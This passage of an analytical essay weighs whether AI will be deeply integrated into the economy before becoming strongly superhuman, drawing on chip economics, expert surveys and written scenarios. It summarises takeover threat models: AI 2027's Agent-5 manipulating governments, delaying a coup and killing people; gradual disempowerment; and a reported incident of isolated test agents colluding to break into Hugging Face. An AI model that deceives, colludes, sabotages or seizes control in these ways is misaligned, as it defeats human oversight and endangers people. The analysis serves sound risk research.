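| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, new abilities) | 7 months | 8 months |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 11 months | 14 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | 19 months | 23 months |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu) | 4.7 years | 5.9 years |

*Calculations from the published rates, each held constant.*

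Some of the fall in price comes from thinner profit margins and cheaper chips, which do not let an existing chip run more agents. The figures in the middle column are therefore somewhat optimistic. Even so, a shortage of chips would probably delay the automation of any particular kind of office work by only a year or two.

A delay of a year or two could still determine whether AI is deeply integrated into the economy before it becomes strongly superhuman. If the first roughly human-level agents cost $1,000 an hour, few firms would use them for ordinary work until the price fell. At the average rate of price decline, that would take more than half of a two-year takeoff. But an AI laboratory could afford them from the first day, because one good idea for training the next model might be worth millions.

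### Why demand may grow faster still

Cheaper AI has so far led people to use much more of it. According to Epoch AI's May analysis, the number of tokens people and firms use was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them at a fixed model size grew 3.4-fold. The gap between these growth rates has probably narrowed since. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. That would still be well short of tenfold growth in demand.

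Agents account for much of this demand for computing. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading what they had already seen. A programmer's agent may go through a long project hundreds of times, changing one line at a time. Storing a record of the session lets chips avoid most of the repeated calculation, but the record takes up memory, and Downing reports that this demand could worsen an existing memory shortage. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says that long sessions like these now dominate the traffic that AI companies serve.

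Chips generate far fewer tokens per second when they have to process more text for each request. Epoch AI calculated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if each request included 8,000 tokens of input. If each request included 128,000 tokens that had to be processed from scratch, they could generate only 500 million. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. With the longer requests, programmers alone might therefore have used all of those chips' capacity.

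The strongest agents are also expensive for a single employee. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If 100 million American knowledge workers each used $2,400 worth a day, as OpenAI's median researcher does, the bill for 250 working days would be $60 trillion, about twice the country's annual output. Until prices fall, use on this scale will therefore be limited to people whose work is extremely valuable.

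Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. Deep integration could still continue if smaller models were good enough for most office work, though so far they have been less reliable than larger ones.

### Chips for research or for customers

A laboratory cannot use the same chip to serve customers and develop its next model at the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They could have increased their computing power three- to fivefold without any new chips being made, if they had been able to buy or rent all the chips held by other companies and governments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's computing power increased about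 17-fold in two years.

If laboratories use most new chips to serve customers, firms could adopt AI faster and less computing power would be left for research, which favours deep integration before strongly superhuman AI. If they use most of them for research, the takeoff period would probably be shorter and firms would pay more for scarcer agents, which favours strongly superhuman AI coming first. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that leading companies will shift computing power towards automating their research, and that a company could run about a million fast copies of its AI on 6% of its chips.

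The same number of chips makes a far bigger difference to a laboratory's research than to the whole economy. If a laboratory set aside 100,000 chips and each ran 14 agents, as in the Kimi example, the 1.4 million agents could work as many hours as 5.9 million full-time employees. That would add about 6% to the hours worked by American knowledge workers, but it would be more than a thousand times the hours worked by a laboratory's staff of 5,000. A laboratory could therefore automate its own research long before there were enough chips to automate everyone else's work.

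Research would not become a thousand times faster, because experiments also need chips, and it is for these chips that research would compete most directly with customers. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and too few chips to test their ideas would have a strong reason to divert chips from its paying chatbot users.

But AI companies have financial reasons to keep serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes, and a company that stopped serving customers would need investors to cover bills like that. High prices during a shortage would also make each chip more profitable to rent out. For a laboratory that still depends on this income, serving customers helps pay for later research.

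If there were a glut of chips instead, more of them might go to research. Li and Bye calculate that leading developers will earn about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if their revenue keeps growing fivefold annually. Selling 20% of the projected computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. If customers don't want that much, some chips that owners have already paid for will sit unrented, and a laboratory could use them to run more experiments at little extra cost. Weak demand from ordinary firms could therefore slow deep integration while speeding up AI research, unless it also led investors to fund fewer chips.

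## Forecasts and expert surveys: what people expect to come first

Hardly any survey asks whether AI will be deeply integrated into the economy before it becomes strongly superhuman. Many ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and a few ask how much people will use it. Pairs of answers can suggest which the respondents expect first, although the best-known pair is misleading.

### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

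In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their forecasts for two events that seem almost the same. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do this for every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

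Both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between these dates should not be read as the time researchers expect adoption to take. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. Sarma and colleagues come close to treating the gap as adoption time when they write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. That reading would mean that AI researchers overwhelmingly expect superhuman AI to come before deep economic integration.

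Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Respondents may have ignored the instruction, or thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Those who got the occupations question had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had a similar gap, and its respondents put the automation of all labour 122 years away. Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023, respondents asked to give dates for fixed probabilities put machines that could do every task 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed dates put them 34 years away.

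The survey also asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years after it could do every task. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Interpolation puts the 50% point roughly 17 to 24 years after AI could do every task, depending on the method. If AI's share of cognitive and operational work was 10% at the start of that period and took 20 years to reach 90%, it would be above 80% by the 50% point. So the typical researcher in 2023 seems to have expected a takeoff slow enough for deep integration to come first, though they may not have thought about adoption.

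This is weak evidence, though. The median answer to the two-year question was also 10% in 2016 and 2022. Oddly, ChatGPT's arrival changed many of the researchers' dates but not this answer.

### A panel that forecasts both ability and use

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make new forecasts every month. The median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of American working hours in 2030. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small prediction market on the same question, has a median between 20 and 25%. The market's page also lists the panel's forecasts of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. An S-shaped curve through the panel's figures for 2025 and 2030 would reach half of all working hours around 2035 and 90% around 2041.

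The panel expects very capable AI much later than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

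The panel's answers imply that AI will assist with most working hours well before it outperforms strong professionals, let alone becomes strongly superhuman. But people will still be working during those hours, so the panel could be right about both dates even if most firms could still manage without AI in 2041.

### Economists' forecasts for fast AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking which will come first, because they specified what AI could do and asked what would then happen to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

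All participants read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The instructions also said that regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration could delay the use of AI.

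On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate scenario 47%. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. Superforecasters expect 4.0% and the AI experts 5.3%. The economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and attribute around half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

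These economists expect most of today's workers, or their successors, to still have jobs twenty years after AI could do most work as cheaply as people. This suggests that if AI advances quickly, they expect it to become superhuman long before it is deeply integrated into the economy. Employment is an imperfect guide, since people could keep their jobs and mostly supervise AI, but the growth forecasts also support this reading. An extra percentage point a year would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050, which seems very little if AI had taken over most cognitive work.

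The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) lists the economists' reasons. Many pointed to the decades that electrification, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, or to the years needed to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The forecasts therefore rest largely on historical cases that anyone can consult, and should not count as separate evidence that adoption will be slow.

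The economists may also not have taken the rapid scenario literally. Their 80% range for growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7% a year. In the growth model that 80,000 Hours describes, growth reaches 30% with cheap general-purpose robots, and the rapid scenario includes robots of about that ability. An economist who privately thought such robots impossible by 2030 would probably give a low number. An economist could also accept the scenario and reasonably reject the model, perhaps because governments might restrict the robots or factories might make too few.

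*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) explains the wide range of growth forecasts by saying that AI researchers anticipate AGI and most economists do not. But the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%, and most of the disagreement about the economy in 2050 came from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it. However, only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and economists who consider AI overhyped may have been less willing to spend eight hours on it.

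### Individual forecasts and prediction platforms

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett | April 2025 | US economic growth above 5% a year | 2035 to 2040 |
| Ege Erdil | April 2025 | US economic growth above 5% a year | 2055 to 2060 |
| Three *AI 2027* authors | November 2025 | AI that does virtually everything at least as well as top humans, faster and more cheaply | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
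| Metaculus | April 2026 | First "general AI system", by the platform's criteria | 2032 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in office work | 2050, if before 2100 |

*AI 2027* and the expert panel differ by fifteen years or more on when advanced AI will arrive, which is enough to change whether deep integration or strongly superhuman AI comes first. If strongly superhuman AI arrived between 2032 and 2035, soon after the dates in *AI 2027*, it would come before deep integration. On the curve through the panel's adoption forecasts, AI would then be assisting in 30 to 54% of working hours and doing much less than that by itself. If AGI instead arrived on the panel's date, adoption on the same curve would be almost complete before takeoff began.

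Barnett and Erdil, both at Epoch AI when they made these forecasts, predicted an economic effect rather than an AI ability. The dates come from OscarD's *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* (2025), which an AI wrote and OscarD did not check against the recording. Erdil's dates would help in judging the order, but it is unclear when he expected AI to be able to do remote work. He told Patel around 2045, which would be ten to fifteen years before growth passed 5%. His date in the summary is around 2055, which would leave hardly any gap.

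Forecasts on Metaculus, which collects them from thousands of people, have moved the most. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date for a general AI system moved from 2062, as forecast in 2020, to 2032, as forecast in April 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms need checkable criteria, which tend to be easier to meet than broader ideas of AGI, so their dates will probably be earlier than those in surveys.

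Scott Alexander, one of the few people who have dated both superhuman ability and the automation of knowledge jobs, puts superhuman AI first.

### Who expects which order

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreements about AGI to three questions: whether current methods are good enough, how fast takeoff will be and how quickly AI will spread. They consider the last especially hard to settle in advance, because today's adoption figures are of little use for predicting the spread of systems that could help deploy themselves. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Tawil (2026) sorts views about jobs into those of "the alarmed", "the patient" and "the excited".

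| Group | Expected progress in ability | Expected adoption | Order this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | AGI by the early 2030s, then rapid gains | Fast | Probably strongly superhuman AI first |
| Paradigm-shift advocates | AGI in the 2030s to 2050s or later, after new ideas | Uncertain | Deep integration first, if weaker AI is useful enough |
| Economic sceptics | Possibly fast | Slow | Strongly superhuman AI first |
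| The alarmed | Most white-collar tasks within about a decade | Fast | Depends on the takeoff period |
| The patient | Slow | Several decades | Depends on which is slower |

*The first three groups are from Sarma and colleagues and the last two from Tawil. The final column is an inference.*

People who are excited about AI expect it to create more jobs than it destroys, which is compatible with deep economic integration coming either before or after strongly superhuman AI. People who favour redesigning work around AI could hold this view whether they expected superintelligence in 2030 or never.

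The alarmed and the patient usually disagree about both AI's ability and its adoption, so we can't infer from someone's camp alone whether they expect deep integration or strongly superhuman AI to come first. Deep integration is most likely to come first if AI improves slowly and firms adopt it quickly. Patel holds something like this view, and Tawil cites his argument about learning on the job in support of the patient. But even Patel thinks AI might become superintelligent soon after it can learn as people do.

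### Errors in both directions

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September, five had been resolved, and only one had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. Anthropic reached the 90% figure by February 2026, so for that company the prediction was only slightly early. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but most of the failures were about ordinary work, while the one success was about performance on a test.

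Surveyed experts have more often erred by expecting AI abilities too late. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and solve a famous problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, came three years after the survey. The median expert on the newer panel gave only a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

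The researchers also misjudged which abilities would come first. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house five years before it could prove publishable theorems. When asked to name an occupation that machines would automate last, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs.

Even forecasts for the next few months have been too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

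Adoption forecasts have sometimes been too low too. The panel expected AI to assist in 4% of working hours in 2025, but Bick and colleagues estimated 5.7% for August. But the largest errors have been about abilities whose results a computer can easily check. If forecasters keep underestimating those abilities more than they underestimate adoption, strongly superhuman AI is more likely to come first than the panel's dates suggest. Mathematics may be a special case, though, and the same experts could still be right about hotel management.

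Definitions of advanced AI change between surveys, which makes the forecasts harder to compare. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey about AI that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. That is much easier to achieve than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a later date in one survey than in another may not mean that opinions changed.

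Reports of a forecast can also change its meaning. Wladawsky-Berger writes that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel had predicted what share of its members would choose "rapid" as best describing progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording. That share is not a probability of rapid progress, since someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and therefore certain that most would not.

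AI may soon produce better forecasts than these panels. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they do as well on conditional questions, such as how much of the economy would depend on AI in 2035 if AI reached roughly human level in 2031. Forecasting whether deep integration or strongly superhuman AI will come first depends on answering questions of this kind.

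## Written scenarios and what each order would mean for AI dominance

A detailed story about the future is a poor forecast because each added detail can be wrong. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has an 11% chance of coming true. Sotala accepts this criticism of the usual story in which one AI escapes and takes over, and instead looks for several separate paths that would each end badly. Stories are more useful for checking whether an order of events is consistent. An author who describes events month by month has to explain how the AI gets factories, and readers can then dispute that step.

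### Superintelligence first: *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research.

| Date in the story | Inside OpenBrain | In the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress | Customers have much weaker models |
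| July 2027 | The best model stays in-house | A cheaper version goes on sale as a remote worker |
| September–October 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, make a year's progress every week | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests | Senior officials start relying on Agent-5's advice |
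| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field | OpenBrain releases it to the public |
| End of 2028 | Agent-5 controls nearly all the company's computing power | New factories make a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030 | A successor has replaced Agent-5 | The successor kills almost everyone |

Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could still "pull the plug", and they have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed, so it waits. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments then waive regulations for new industrial zones, where Agent-5 instructs human workers through phones and glasses until there are enough robots.

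Kokotajlo and colleagues put people's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, two and a half years before AI kills them. Most of the economy still runs without Agent-5 then, but Agent-5 has access to the company's computers, senior politicians and military leaders, which is enough to steer decisions. It needs far more integration, mostly physical, before it can do without people. An AI could therefore become dominant long before it is deeply integrated into the economy, if the few institutions that use it most are the ones that could stop it.

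The story's least plausible numbers don't affect the order much. A million robots a month is more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible even by the end of 2030, although they assumed that ordinary engineers would run the expansion. AI's share of remote work is also very high for a product on sale for three months. But slower adoption would leave even less of the economy integrated when superintelligence arrived. The order depends mainly on the eight months between the superhuman programmer and Agent-5, and many takeoff models suggest a longer gap. Kokotajlo has also moved his median date for the full automation of AI research to the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview.

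### Integration first: gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without AI suddenly becoming more intelligent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need them. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. A government that relies on income tax has good reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, it could neglect them and still fund itself.

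Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with income from stocks or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

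The paper gives several reasons why people might not notice and stop this. A company that checks every AI decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and may go out of business. Students have less reason to train for a job that AI might take, so skills can disappear before AI is doing the work. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits lobbying against limits on it.

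The paper probably underrates voting. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners depend on a working majority who expect to retire themselves, and no country has tried supporting nearly everyone this way.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, which is that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress continues, AI that can replace people in nearly every role may not stay roughly human-level for long. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence arriving partway through the scenario. For people to lose control before superintelligence arrives, adoption would have to be very fast or the takeoff period long.

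### Two routes to dominance

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as an open takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions add up until society crosses a critical threshold. Either could lead to AI dominance.

A system on the raw-intelligence route starts with little access and prevails through better planning, persuasion or technology. Moderately capable systems on the integration route have leverage because removing them would be too disruptive, so they can keep their position without outwitting anyone. Suppose a government discovers that the AI clearing the country's payments has been favouring certain banks. Switching it off would stop wages for a month, so the government leaves it running and asks for a fix.

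Sotala's idea of "crucial capabilities" connects the two routes. Being very good at hacking, manipulating people or designing biological weapons could be enough to make an AI dangerous, even if it did not surpass people at everything. How good it must be depends on the world around it. A virus that would devastate a country without vaccines might do little harm in one that could produce them within days. Reliance on AI similarly lowers the ability needed.

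A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose an AI needs control of five systems to prevail: communications, payments, electricity, computing and the armed forces. It already runs m of them and has a chance p of gaining each of the others. If those chances are independent, its overall chance is

p^(5 − m)

An AI with a 50% chance of success at each system would succeed overall 3% of the time if it started with none of them, and 25% of the time if it already ran three. To have an even chance overall, it would need an 87% chance at each remaining system if it ran none, 71% if it ran three and 50% if it ran four.

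The calculation assumes that all the systems AI already runs would act together. But different companies' models might run the payments and the power grid and have no common aim. In July 2026, though, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. These agents all came from one company, so the incident is weaker evidence that agents from rival companies would coordinate than that agents from the same developer can.

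A failed takeover attempt could still be catastrophic. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to do serious global damage, including at least ten million deaths, but not necessarily enough to dominate the world. An AI with a poor chance of winning might act anyway if it expected a rival AI to act first. An economy that relied on many moderately capable systems might therefore be less likely to fall under a single ruler but still face a serious risk of disaster.

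### Warning time and the chance to correct mistakes

If AI gains dominance through raw intelligence, there may be very little warning. In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs in September that Agent-4 is working against them, and by the end of December they can no longer stop it. The evidence is alarming but circumstantial, and it stays inside the company until someone leaks a memo to the press.

Correcting the mistake at that stage would still cause fairly little disruption. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings that split at a committee's six-to-four vote. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4. In the other, it votes to slow down, cuts off the shared memory that lets the copies coordinate, and later replaces Agent-4 with a more transparent model. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses much of its lead over its Chinese rival, but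 the rest of the country can carry on as before.

On the integration route, people might have years of warning, much of it public. Employment would fall, companies would announce that agents had taken over departments, and some systems would fail visibly. But many of the signs would also look like success. Output would rise, goods would become cheaper, and nobody could identify a moment when people lost control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of loss as unintentional and spread across many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after developers had built the systems, by controlling how society adopts them and supporting people who lose their income.

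Individual mistakes are easier to correct on this route. A hospital that dislikes its scheduling agent can buy another, and other hospitals can learn from its bad experience. So people would understand the systems better over time, but they would become less able to manage without them, as happened at the wholesaler whose planners had retired.

AI currently seems unable to prevail by either route. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend. They also doubted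 that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

If limited capability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve and as people give the same models more access. It may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

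### Mixed cases

The two routes can also combine. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, notes that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power might later find a way to become far more capable. Companies usually update the models they use, so the improvement would spread quickly. For example, an electricity firm might hand its grid to an agent in 2031 because the agent is about as good as its engineers. A routine update in 2033 could then put a strongly superhuman system in charge of the grid without anyone having decided to trust such a system with it.

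This could be worse than either route alone, since the AI would have both the access and the intelligence to exploit it. But a society that had lived with human-level agents for several years might have better laws, trained inspectors and other AI systems watching for trouble. These safeguards would help most if the inspectors could still understand what the new model was doing.

In another mixed case, Sotala imagines Google following the strategic advice of an AI that makes the company steadily more powerful, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages competitors' projects. The scenario requires an AI with exceptional skill at a few things and a company that is already too powerful for others to stop. It could happen even if most of the economy didn't depend on AI at all.

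### Policies that could change the order

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the authors' view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

The agreement bans rapid intelligence explosions, makes laboratories publish their research, and lets several companies and countries reach similar levels of AI ability. In the mid-2030s, they pause development once AI outperforms top human experts, and let that AI spread. The economy roughly doubles every year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone receives a "citizens' dividend". Deep integration therefore comes first, as the authors intend. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies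 are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be far better for the world if they automated them last.

One of the group's smaller proposals would also make deep integration more likely to come first. Under this proposal, governments would require laboratories to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a much milder slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws based on five principles, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports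 that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

We can use the S-shaped curve from earlier to estimate how these waits affect the order. Suppose takeoff would last two years without the waits and includes six generations of models, each followed by a full wait. Suppose also that AI starts out doing 10% of cognitive and operational work, and that its share would take ten years to reach 90%.

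| Policy | Length of takeoff | AI's share of work at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 2 years | 21% |
| 14 days per generation | 2.2 years | 23% |
| 60 days per generation | 3 years | 29% |
| 90 days per generation | 3.5 years | 34% |
| Ten-year delay, as in *AI 2040* | 12 years | 96% |

*All inputs except the lengths of the waits and the delay are illustrative.*

On these assumptions, Amodei's speed limit would not be enough for deep integration to come first. The limit would matter more if firms adopted AI quickly. On a five-year adoption curve, waits of 90 days would raise AI's final share from 39% to 70%. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a laboratory could keep doing research with older models while it waited. Six weeks of adoption on the ten-year curve would add less than one percentage point, although Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American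 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Objections to slowing down

Some critics question who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Both objections are stronger against voluntary promises than against a law that binds every company. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

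*AI 2040* depends on much more cooperation. It puts the chance of its scenario, or something like it, at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if that happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the story assumes America makes only good choices, while other countries act naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. One reader commented under the announcement of *AI 2040* that it overlooks a simpler political response, in which the American government takes over the AI companies.

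The deal could also collapse. By then the world would have accumulated perhaps 10 or 100 times as many chips, so a renewed race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. The proposed solution is to make progress reversible by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or they could be built in a third country, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

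This safeguard would become very damaging to use as integration deepened. In 2029, destroying the new data centres would mainly hurt AI companies. By 2037, with only 8% of Americans in paid work, the chips in them might be running farms, hospitals and water supplies. The prospect of such damage might deter governments from breaking the agreement, but it would also make them reluctant to shut down AI systems that had begun to misbehave. A delay meant to reduce the danger from AI's raw intelligence would then have increased the leverage AI gains from being integrated into the economy.

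Kulveit and colleagues' argument raises a related problem for the citizens' dividend. Kokotajlo worries that governments have less incentive to care about people who are "just mouths to feed", yet his plan relies on governments to keep paying them. Spreading AI across many companies, as the plan proposes, should stop any one company from withholding essential services, but it would do less to help people who no longer have work and so can't bargain by refusing to do it.

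Amodei has said that people should never "surrender human free will" to AI and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, distinguishes whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work, and observes that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate. The two questions may become inseparable if a parliament keeps the legal right to switch off its AI systems but the country cannot feed itself without them.

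Governments could use the extra time to limit this dependence. They could require power companies, banks and hospitals to keep staff who can work without AI and to practise doing so, much as hospitals already prepare for power cuts. These staff would be expensive and seem unnecessary in most years. *AI 2040* allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved, so a country might have to pay these staff for decades.
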